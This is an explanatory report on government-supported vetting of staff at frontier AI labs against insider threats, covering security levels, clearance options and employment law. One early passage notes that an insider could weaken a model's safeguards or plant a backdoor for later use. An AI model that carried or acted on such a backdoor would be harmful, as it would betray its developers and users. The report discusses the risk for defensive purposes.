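# Government-supported personnel vetting against insider threats at frontier AI labs

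## What is government-supported vetting, and what could it add at an AI lab?

Personnel vetting checks whether an organisation can trust a person with sensitive access, both before hiring and throughout their employment. Most employers do a little vetting, but governments do much more because they have secrets to protect and can search criminal, counterintelligence and terrorism records that private employers cannot. In government-supported vetting, an agency uses some of these records to check a company's staff, and the company learns something about the result. The US government already does this for defence contractors and port workers, among others. In 2025 researchers proposed extending it to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

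Government-supported vetting is meant to reduce insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether willingly, under pressure or through carelessness. Unlike an outsider, an insider doesn't have to break in because they already have a login.

### What an insider could take or damage

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the data and the research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

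Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how behind AI progress sits in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, so someone can pass it on in a conversation. A rival who obtained the latest methods could skip years of work. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

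A lab also holds unreleased models. An insider might be able to do harm just by using one, without copying it, particularly if it lacks the refusals and filters that the public version will have. An insider who can edit code or training data could also weaken those safeguards or plant a hidden weakness for later use. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a backdoor that a foreign adversary installs in peacetime and saves for a war. The backdoor would not hurt the company's profits in the meantime, which is one of his reasons for doubting that commercial incentives will produce enough security.

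### Who the insiders are

The recruited spy works for a foreign intelligence service, out of conviction or for money. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied for money. Both held security clearances. Some spies are recruited before they are hired. A capable service can train people, help them become strong candidates and use them years later, and RAND notes that the service need not have had a particular company in mind when it began.

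Recruiters also lie about who they are. A foreign state's recruiter might approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, pose as a sympathiser, and offer a plan to slow it down. If the employee went along with it, he would not know that he was working for a foreign state, so he could not disclose it on a questionnaire.

A coerced insider may be perfectly loyal. Coercion usually works through threats to family. RAND, for example, cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their relatives. This risk is awkward for AI labs, which employ many researchers born abroad, because the vulnerability comes from where a person's parents live and not from anything the person has done.

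A thief acting for a competitor wants money, a better job or their own company. US prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. His case suggests that commercial theft can be hard to distinguish from espionage.

Saboteurs want to do damage, and may be angry about a demotion, believe that the lab's work is dangerous, or take orders from a government. Careless employees mean no harm, but they click on the wrong link or say too much at a conference. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intentions. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

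Vetting is better suited to some of these people than others. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, which sets out the main options for government help, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) concede that many vetting processes look for national security threats such as terrorism or espionage, and so might miss negligence or financial motives. Vetting is therefore best suited to finding spies. It can only partly address coerced employees, because an investigator can discover relatives abroad but cannot know whether anyone will ever threaten them.

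### How vetting works

The US security clearance is the fullest form of government-supported vetting. It starts with a background investigation. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against official records and interview the applicant, and often people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency, runs most of these investigations.

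The next step is adjudication, in which an official uses written criteria to decide what the facts mean for the person's access. The adjudicator weighs how serious and recent a problem is and whether anything offsets it, so a large debt or a brother in Shanghai does not settle the matter by itself. If the decision is favourable, the person receives a clearance, which makes them eligible for access to classified information. Investigation and adjudication are separate jobs, so a government could investigate for a lab and leave the decision to the lab.

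Approval used to hold until a periodic reinvestigation years later. Under continuous vetting, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now continue after approval. These checks can pick up an arrest or a sudden debt, but not a change in someone's intentions.

Within a lab's own systems, access limits restrict what a person can reach, whoever they are, and monitoring picks up what they do there. Vetting instead examines a person's history, ties and the pressures on them, mostly before there is any conduct at work to observe.

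Access limits alone can greatly reduce the risk from insiders. Among other measures, RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make copies of the weights, and giving researchers who need flexible access an output quota of perhaps one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need over eighty years to take a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its full size, but taking a tenth of the model would still require about eight years.

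Vetting could help a lab decide whether to trust those 20 people and whoever maintains the quota system. A quota on a server can't stop a researcher from leaking a training method they have memorised. A lab can divide up such knowledge so that few people have all of it, but it still has to trust those few.

### What a government can see

Four kinds of record separate a government check from a private one.

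- Counterintelligence holdings. The FBI or an intelligence agency may have a name from a defector, an intercepted message or an old case. No commercial background-check firm could find it.
- The terrorist watchlist, the government's consolidated list of known or suspected terrorists. It is probably the least relevant to stolen AI models, though port workers already undergo terrorism checks and chemical plants once had to screen their staff against the list.
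- Full criminal histories. A commercial check typically pieces together court records from places where the person admits to having lived. Federal files draw on police forces across the country, although they too have gaps.
- Travel and visa records, which can expose a trip that someone left off a questionnaire, or a visa application with a different career on it.

For an AI lab, the counterintelligence records are the most useful, because the others overlap more with what a diligent employer could learn by asking. But all of these records depend on someone having already left a trace, so a graduate student whom a foreign service will first approach next year does not appear in them today.

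### Where the idea came from

The proposals for AI labs grew out of a wider argument about how well the labs protect themselves. In its 2024 report RAND defined five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups.
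- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

SL3 is the first level to address insider threats. A lab at that level would run background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screen anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. The levels measure protection only against theft of the weights, not against sabotage.

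The 32 experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. However, only two of them specialized in insider threats, and the experts disagreed sharply about what SL4 and SL5 require. RAND did not call for government vetting. It wrote for the companies and left government action out of scope, except to say that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

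Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, has since called for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian infrastructure, to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He says this may require changes to the law, including exemptions from employment rules, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards among the measures for their own top two levels, and say that labs may need government help with some of those measures.

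In March 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for faster security clearances for people in the AI industry, and Nevo makes the same request. This is separate from vetting against insider threats, because it is meant to let lab staff hear classified warnings about threats. Clearing a handful of executives would be enough for that, and would give the lab no information about its other employees.

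### The three options

The division into three comes from Mitch and colleagues, a later RAND team.

Their first proposal is to extend security clearances to lab employees in sensitive roles. DCSA would carry out the full investigation and grant clearances to those who qualify. Because their work is not tied to a federal contract, the clearances would be justified on the ground that the work is of national interest. Cleared staff would then enter continuous vetting. Only US citizens could take part.

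A tailored investigation would use selected parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence agencies, but would not grant a clearance. The government would share its findings on risk with the lab, which would decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. Foreign nationals might be eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would need new legal authority, a programme and procedures before it could begin these investigations.

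Under database screening, a lab would submit the names of people seeking sensitive roles. A lead agency would check them against federal security records for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime, and return a pass or a fail. The proposed lead agency is the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Justice or a new AI security body.

| | Security clearance | Tailored investigation | Database screening |
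|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | DCSA, in full | DCSA, in selected parts, once it has the authority | A lead agency, by searching records |
| Who decides | The government, on the clearance | The lab, on employment and access | The agency, on pass or fail; presumably the lab, on what follows |
| What the lab learns | Whether the person is cleared | Findings about risk | Pass or fail for each category of concern |
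| Who is eligible | US citizens in sensitive roles | Selected staff, possibly including foreign nationals | People seeking sensitive roles; the proposal sets no citizenship rule |

A tailored investigation gives the lab the most information but is the least available option. Database screening places little burden on anyone, but an employer can infer almost nothing from a "fail" without an explanation, and a "pass" means only that the search found no match.

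Mitch and colleagues place all three in a voluntary partnership between government and industry, alongside shared standards, intelligence-sharing and government teams that test a lab's defences. They rate this partnership "low" for security, the lowest of their four governance models, because it improves security only in particular areas and only at firms that choose to engage. Its advantage is that it places a light burden on companies. They rate mandatory standards under an act of Congress "high", an authorisation scheme for companies that sell to the federal government "medium", and an industry-run certification "medium-low".

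The rating covers the partnership as a whole, with no separate score for vetting. Vetting also need not be voluntary. The chemical-plant screening that the paper cites as a precedent was legally required of the plants. So far, the US government has described vetting in terms of partnership. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, lists help with personnel vetting as one possible form of cooperation with companies.

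## What can AI companies check on their own, and where does the law stop them?

Until government help arrives, labs have to vet people themselves. A private employer can confirm an applicant's degree, call former managers, search court records, read the applicant's papers and social media posts, and ask about outside jobs or foreign funding. It is hard to establish how much of this the labs do, because they publish little about it and most of the public detail comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

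### What the labs have promised

The most specific commitment is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Companies that sign it agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or to the systems that control that access. They also agree to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and to test employees' integrity periodically. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the code is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta declined. The code doesn't specify what a background check must include, so a lab could presumably comply by searching for convictions without asking about foreign ties.

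California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", but the company chooses the method.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. The companies mostly promise to guard against insiders by restricting access. Microsoft commits to protecting high-risk models against insider threats, and limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. Meta would restrict access to a model at its highest risk level to a small number of experts. Cohere guards unreleased weights more tightly than its other systems. None of the passages that METR quotes on protecting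 weights mentions a background check.

Some companies have committed to less protection against insiders than their frameworks first suggest. Google DeepMind's security levels follow RAND's, in which protection against insiders starts at level 3. Google DeepMind recommends only level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research. The policy Anthropic had in late 2025, which it replaced in February 2026, listed employees among the attackers it aimed to stop, but included state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods. That seems to leave out a foreign intelligence service that recruits a particular researcher.

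### What reporters have found

By 2025 some labs had reportedly begun vetting staff to prevent theft, but Mitch and colleagues found few details and relied on two press articles from 2024. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, described smaller firms that "just haven't thought about it at all", although Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years. He added that regional FBI offices will brief an AI developer on the insider threats it could face. These briefings are a form of government help, but they are too general for a company to use in deciding whether to hire a particular applicant.

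The labs have since started looking for counterintelligence staff. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all advertised such jobs in the last couple of years, and that this is new at frontier AI firms. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to the same story, which The Straits Times ran as *Help wanted*. OpenAI is hiring a senior security investigator and lists counterintelligence as a key skill. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, also joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. But people in those roles don't screen job applicants, so their appointments reveal little about vetting.

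Training is better documented. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint, described OpenAI sessions about a spy who brings their own child to a playground and befriends an employee there. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. It also warns them about seduction, using a story about a foreign intelligence service that sent a blond woman, then a redhead, then a young man to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. This training is aimed at employees who are approached after they are hired.

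On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer notes that the charge is for illegal recording, not trade-secret theft or acting as a foreign agent. An investigator would have wanted to know about the contact with the royal, but a check before hiring could have found it only if the contact had already begun.

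Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026). In the text NDTV carried, five people told Reuters that staff had gone to top executives and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. The employees were worried about access, because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

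OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources said the same. Another source said that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. On 2 November OpenAI announced that outside researchers would help it test its defences in a new "security sprint".

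The employees' accounts are anonymous and partly describe past practice, but according to Reuters, OpenAI did not deny that engineers could read code for projects they didn't work on. Such broad access makes vetting harder, because a lab has to trust everyone who can access something valuable. A lab might vet 20 people with access to the weights very thoroughly, but it could hardly do the same for every engineer.

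### What a lab may ask, test and act on

Most employment law allows vetting but regulates when a company may run checks, what it must tell the person and which reasons it may act on.

California's Fair Chance Act bars employers with five or more staff from considering an applicant's convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. This goes further than the rule Mitch and colleagues mention, that employers can't ask about criminal history on an initial job application. After making the offer, the employer can run a check. Before withdrawing the offer, it must weigh how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. It must also send the applicant a written notice with any report it relied on, wait at least five business days for a reply, and send a second notice if it withdraws the offer. Employers generally can't consider arrests that never led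 to a conviction.

This mostly affects timing, and it doesn't protect spies, who probably have clean records anyway. The act also exempts employers that another law requires to check criminal records. If Congress made vetting compulsory for certain AI jobs, the exemption should apply, but it probably wouldn't cover a voluntary partnership with the government.

Lie detectors are the one method that labs mostly can't use. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require, request or even suggest a lie-detector test, or punish someone for refusing one. A lab cannot polygraph applicants. When investigating a specific loss, such as from theft or industrial espionage, it can ask a current employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to what went missing and the lab explains in writing why it reasonably suspects them. Even then, it can't fire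 someone on the result alone. The act also has a counterintelligence exemption that allows the federal government to test employees of Pentagon contractors and of contractors to certain intelligence agencies, which might include a lab with a defence contract.

Discrimination law matters more because many AI researchers were born abroad. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with 15 or more staff from treating people differently because of their national origin. A lab may ask every applicant for a sensitive job about foreign funding and contacts with foreign officials, but it may not single out those born in China for these questions.

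Under Title VII's national-security exception, an employer can turn someone away for not meeting a job requirement imposed by a government security programme that was set up under a statute or executive order. A legally required clearance is the obvious example. A lab's own security policy would not qualify, and a voluntary vetting scheme that imposes no requirement probably wouldn't either.

Citizenship comes under a different statute, the Immigration and Nationality Act, which bars employers with four or more staff from refusing to hire citizens, refugees, asylees or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Researchers on temporary work visas do not have this protection, though they can still complain of national-origin discrimination. A lab can't reserve jobs with access to model weights for US citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract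 requires citizenship for those jobs. Export-control law adds further duties. Companies in other industries handle these through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology.

Together, these rules push a lab towards asking what people have done and whom they deal with rather than where they were born. That is probably better for security too, since the spies Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were both American citizens.

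### Hiring an outside investigator

The rules that most hinder counterintelligence apply when a company pays someone else to investigate. Despite its name, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers most reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life that an outside firm assembles for an employer. Before obtaining a report, the employer must tell the person in a separate document that it may do so, and get their written permission. Before rejecting or dismissing anyone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights.

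California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds further requirements. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the Act is especially relevant because most frontier labs have their headquarters in the state. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and offer the person a copy of the report, even if the report is favourable and the person gets the job. An employer that breaches the Act can owe the person their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

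Suppose a lab in San Francisco is about to hire a researcher who will work with model weights. A former colleague of his tells the lab that he is paid by an institute linked to a foreign intelligence service. He did not mention this on his application, so the lab hires an outside investigator. If the ordinary rules apply, the lab has to do the following.

1. Before the investigation starts, the lab gives him a separate notice that it may obtain a report on his character, reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living for employment purposes. The notice names the investigator and describes the nature and scope of the inquiry, but need not mention the tip. He must then agree in writing. If he refuses, the lab can generally stop considering him.
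2. The investigator interviews people who know him. A damaging claim from one of them can go into the report only if the investigator has made a reasonable effort to confirm it independently, or if that person was the best possible source.
3. If he ticked a box asking for a copy, the lab must send him one within three business days of receiving the report.
4. If the lab wants to reject him because of the report, it must first send him the report and the summary of his rights, whether or not he ticked the box. The federal statute sets no waiting period, and employers commonly allow about five business days for a reply.
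5. After rejecting him, the lab tells him which firm supplied the report, that the firm did not make the decision, and that he can get a free copy and dispute what it contains.

If the man really is an agent, the report shows him what the lab knows and what it missed. The investigator can withhold the names of the people interviewed, but the man may still work out who they were. The first notice reveals little, as long as the lab sends the same one to every applicant for such jobs.

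Both statutes have an exception for suspected misconduct. When a lab suspects a current employee of stealing files, it can usually bring in an investigator without telling the employee first, though federal law requires it to give the employee a summary afterwards if it acts on the findings. The exception applies less clearly to applicants. Lying on an application might count as wrongdoing under the California act, but a foreign salary alone does not, and the federal exception covers misconduct relating to employment, which fits an employee better than an applicant. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the lab to send the notices before investigating an applicant.

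Most of these duties don't apply if the lab's own employees investigate, which may be one more reason to hire former intelligence officers. Even then, California employers who collect public records on an applicant, such as convictions or lawsuits, must normally share them with the applicant, and the state's general privacy law lets applicants ask a large company what information it holds about them. An in-house team also has fewer contacts abroad than a specialist firm.

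### Should Congress override the California rule?

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies counter economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), he argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He said a technology company currently has no way to know whether a new hire draws a second salary from a programme affiliated with the Chinese military. He asked Congress to preempt the statute (override it with federal law) and to give technology companies federal authority to run the checks.

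Lyons has a point about trained agents, because a copy of the report is useful intelligence to them. But "prevents" is too strong. ICRAA allows the check and requires the employer to be open about it, and his testimony leaves out the exception for suspected misconduct. Many applicants, such as someone with an awkward but innocent link to a foreign university, won't use the report to evade detection, so being open with them does the lab no harm.

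The main argument for the disclosure rules is that investigators make mistakes. They confuse people who share a name, especially a Chinese name, because many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. An applicant who never sees the report can't point out that it describes a different Wei Zhang. Because there are only a handful of frontier labs, one such error could seriously damage a career. Secrecy would also make national-origin discrimination harder to detect, since a rejected applicant wouldn't know what the lab had held against them.

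Some of Lyons's own testimony supports letting people reply. He says researchers in Chinese talent programmes, which recruit scientists and engineers working abroad, frequently do not know that the sponsoring organisation works for the Chinese government. Such a researcher has useful information for a lab and might be willing to cut the tie, but the lab will not find this out if it rejects them without saying why.

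Just Security proposes a narrower override. Congress would set aside only the relevant procedures in ICRAA and similar state laws for defined sensitive AI roles, and leave the protections in place for everyone else. This seems much easier to defend than Lyons's version, which would cover technology companies in general. The effect of the narrower override would depend on which jobs Congress listed, and labs would have a strong incentive to ask for a long list.

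If either version overrode only state law, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require a lab to give an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. Overriding ICRAA would mainly help when a lab hires the person anyway and wants to keep its concerns private, perhaps while limiting their access or monitoring them more closely. Congress would also have to amend the federal act before a lab could withhold the findings from applicants it rejects.

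That act already lets a federal agency deciding on someone's access to classified information skip the advance copy if the agency's head finds in writing that providing it would, for example, compromise classified information or seriously jeopardise the investigation. Private employers have no equivalent exemption. Congress could write one for AI labs, but someone would have to make the written finding, and a company is poorly placed to judge whether it needs secrecy. Just Security also suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation on access, which might avoid much of the problem.

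## How would extending security clearances to lab staff work?

The security clearance system exists to decide who may see government secrets, and most people at a frontier lab never need to see any. This complicates extending clearances to AI labs, which otherwise looks like the simplest of the three options because the government already has the investigators, written criteria and monitoring. When the government vets someone for a clearance, it keeps its findings and tells the employer only the outcome.

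### One researcher's clearance

Suppose a lab wins a Pentagon contract to adapt a model for classified networks and wants one of its researchers to work on the project. She grew up in Chengdu, where her parents still live, and became a US citizen eight years ago. She also advises a start-up in Singapore.

A lab employee can't apply for a clearance herself. Her employer has to request it, and normally needs a facility clearance first, which is the government's decision that the company is eligible for access to classified information. The company can't apply for that itself either. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must need classified information to meet a government requirement. Part 117 contains the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the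 government protects the classified information it shares with contractors.

DCSA, which handles this for the Pentagon, then examines the company. The company must be legally based in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme all need personal clearances.

Foreign ownership may be the harder test for an AI lab. DCSA asks whether a foreign investor could influence the company in a way that exposes classified information, and can require safeguards before approval. Several frontier labs have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds and should expect questions about it, though a minority stake doesn't disqualify a company.

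A facility clearance does not clear the people who work there. DCSA also treats a parent company and its subsidiary separately. A lab could therefore put its government work in a subsidiary, and most of its researchers might never go through the clearance process.

The lab can put this researcher forward only if it determines that access to classified information is essential to her work on the contract. (If she were a new hire, the lab would also have to wait until she had accepted a written offer.) She proves her citizenship with an original document, gives her fingerprints and fills in the clearance questionnaire, Standard Form 86.

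Someone in the lab's security office checks that the employee's clearance form is complete. This reviewer may not share her answers within the company or use them for anything else. So although the office sees a detailed list of her foreign relatives, contacts and business interests, the lab can't use it to decide whether she should have access to model weights.

Investigators then check the applicant's answers against official records. Under President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the basis of the modern clearance system, they can ask the Treasury to search its databases of currency transactions, foreign bank accounts and suspected money laundering, which no private employer could do.

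The rest of the process depends on the level of clearance. For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her, and some agencies require a polygraph. LawAI, a legal research institute, estimates in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that Top Secret with access to intelligence material can take from six months to over a year. The applicant may be able to start sooner on a temporary clearance if investigators have found nothing adverse so far.

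### What the adjudicator looks for

The adjudicator applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4, whose criteria apply across the government. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. For each guideline, the directive lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can offset it.

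Four of them bear most directly on AI staff:

- Foreign influence covers relatives, friends and property abroad that someone could use to put pressure on the person. The researcher's parents fall under this guideline. The adjudicator considers which country they live in, how close she is to them and whether they have ties to its government, and weighs this against her ties to the United States.
- Foreign preference covers acts that favour another country over the United States, such as taking a post in a foreign government. Dual citizenship alone is not disqualifying, but hiding a foreign passport may be.
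- Financial considerations cover debts a person can't pay and wealth they can't explain. This guideline may reveal less at an AI lab than elsewhere, because many researchers own valuable stock, which gives them an innocent explanation for sudden wealth.
- Outside activities cover work for foreign companies, governments or individuals, whether or not it is paid. The start-up in Singapore belongs here. So would a second salary from a Chinese talent programme, if investigators found it.

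The guideline on protected information is also relevant, because it covers a company's confidential information as well as the government's. If the researcher had taken code from a previous employer, that would count against her.

Other guidelines are a poorer fit. LawAI warns that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage experts, especially in places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. A history of drug use could make someone vulnerable to blackmail, but in most cases it is probably a weak predictor of whether they would give a model to a foreign state.

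Clinton's order requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. It also forbids discrimination by national origin, so adjudicators can't hold the researcher's birthplace against her, though they can hold where her parents live against her.

### After approval

If the decision is favourable, she signs a non-disclosure agreement and enters continuous vetting. She also takes on reporting duties under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which the Department of Defense (2020) extended to all contractor staff with clearances. She must report personal foreign travel in advance, any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence officer, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. She would not usually have to report an ordinary working relationship with a foreign colleague at the lab.

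Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the lab also has to report adverse information about employees with clearances, though not rumours, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. It must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites. A company might not be liable for defamation for reports the rule requires, which should make it less reluctant to report.

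These duties might be worth more to a lab than the original investigation, since they can bring in new information long after the person is hired. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan was in regular contact with a foreign royal about a job. An employee with a clearance would probably have to report such contact, but Alfozan is Saudi, so he presumably couldn't have held an ordinary clearance.

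### Does the authority reach a lab with no classified contract?

If the researcher were instead training the lab's next commercial model and had access to its weights, the lab would no longer have grounds to request a clearance for her. Yet she would probably be a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than when she worked on the Pentagon contract.

Clinton's order, in its original text, covers government employees, the staff of contractors, licensees and grantees, and anyone else who an agency's head determines is acting on the agency's behalf. An agency could perhaps use this last category for lab staff who help it test models. But each person would still have to need access to classified information to perform or assist in a government function, and training a commercial model is not one.

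The order also requires agencies to approve no more clearances than they need. An agency may not grant a clearance just so that someone can move around a secure site more easily. A lab would want clearances for a similar purpose, as a general mark of trust for people who work near sensitive things.

Even a lab with a classified contract could request clearances only for the people working on that contract, not for the hundreds working on its commercial models. Part 117 limits a contractor to the minimum number of requests that its contracts require, and forbids it from building up a "cache of cleared employees".

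The government also can't simply classify the weights. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, it can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it. A lab's weights are unclassified private property, even if they could be dangerous in the wrong hands. If the lab trained a separate version on classified data, that version's weights would presumably be classified, but the commercial original would not.

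Mitch and colleagues would base clearances on the national interest instead of a contract, and they mention a need for new authority only for the tailored investigation. The order and the rule suggest that clearances would need new authority too, at least for staff whose only sensitive access is to the lab's own models.

The president could amend the order without Congress, and the Pentagon could then revise the rule. A statute would be more durable, and nuclear law provides a model for one. The Energy Department's clearance procedures, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, as well as to classified information. Congress could similarly require clearances for access to the weights of the most capable models.

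Without a new law, the Energy Department is unlikely to be a route to clearances for AI lab staff. Its procedures are not strictly limited to employees and contractors, since they can apply to "other persons designated by the Secretary of Energy", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). But the department's clearances cover access to classified information and nuclear material such as plutonium, and designating an AI researcher would not put model weights in either category.

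New authority to grant clearances would not solve the problem of citizenship discrimination. Apart from rare grants of limited access, only citizens can get a clearance, so a lab that required one for jobs with access to the weights would in effect reserve those jobs for citizens. To make that lawful, the government might have to make the clearance compulsory for those jobs, which doesn't fit well with the voluntary partnership Mitch and colleagues envision.

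### The Homeland Security precedent

The government already clears some people who have no federal job or contract. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsors clearances for people who protect critical infrastructure, such as power plants and banks, so that it can share classified information with them. President Obama's Executive Order 13549 (2010) set up the system for sharing secrets with state, local, tribal and private-sector officials. His Executive Order 13691 (2015) extended DHS's role in sharing classified information about cyber threats.

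A federal official, not the company, has to nominate an employee, using a short form that states the person's employer, job and citizenship. An early DHS privacy assessment shows that the form also required a justification of the person's need for classified information. A senior official at the nominating agency approves the request, and DHS security staff then collect the more sensitive personal details and open the online questionnaire.

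According to a later assessment, DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, the programme is built for Secret clearances. The investigation would therefore normally be the lighter kind, based mostly on records. That may be enough for someone who attends occasional briefings, but it is a weaker check on an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service might have prepared for years.

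The programme is also small. In *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), CISA cut its estimate of the number of requests from 660 to 550 a year. The estimate covers only requests, so it doesn't show how many people received or hold a clearance. If five labs each nominated 200 researchers in one year, the number of requests would nearly triple.

The sponsoring agency may also limit how many clearances it sponsors. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes a fact sheet that the Transportation Security Administration wrote to explain the process to its own staff. It covers how transport companies apply, which types of employee the agency would consider, and whether the agency caps the number of clearances it will sponsor.

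DHS could probably sponsor some people at AI labs for clearances without any change in the law. *Title 6, §662* of the U.S. Code requires it to open the application process to representatives of industry councils and information-sharing groups, and to owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The list also includes "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate", as quoted in DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program Request Form*. A lab's head of security could qualify under this last category even if the lab isn't designated as critical infrastructure.

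A related DHS programme might suit a lab that has never handled classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020) describes the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, in which DHS decides on clearances for critical-infrastructure partners and takes on much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do. Its definitions use the list of sectors in a 2013 presidential directive. That list includes information technology, where a lab would fit most naturally, though it doesn't name AI.

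Neither programme solves the problem of how to vet researchers who work only on commercial models. The statute lets DHS choose who may apply, but the purpose is still to share classified information, and a researcher whom the Secretary considers appropriate may still have no reason to see any.

### Briefing a few people or vetting many

Much of the discussion about clearances for AI labs is about sharing intelligence rather than vetting staff. Mitch and colleagues discuss clearances for this purpose, citing the proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic sent the White House in March 2025 for its AI action plan. Anthropic called for faster clearances and "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies".

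In a classified briefing, a chief executive and a head of security could learn that a foreign intelligence service was targeting a particular team, and decide how to respond. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions.

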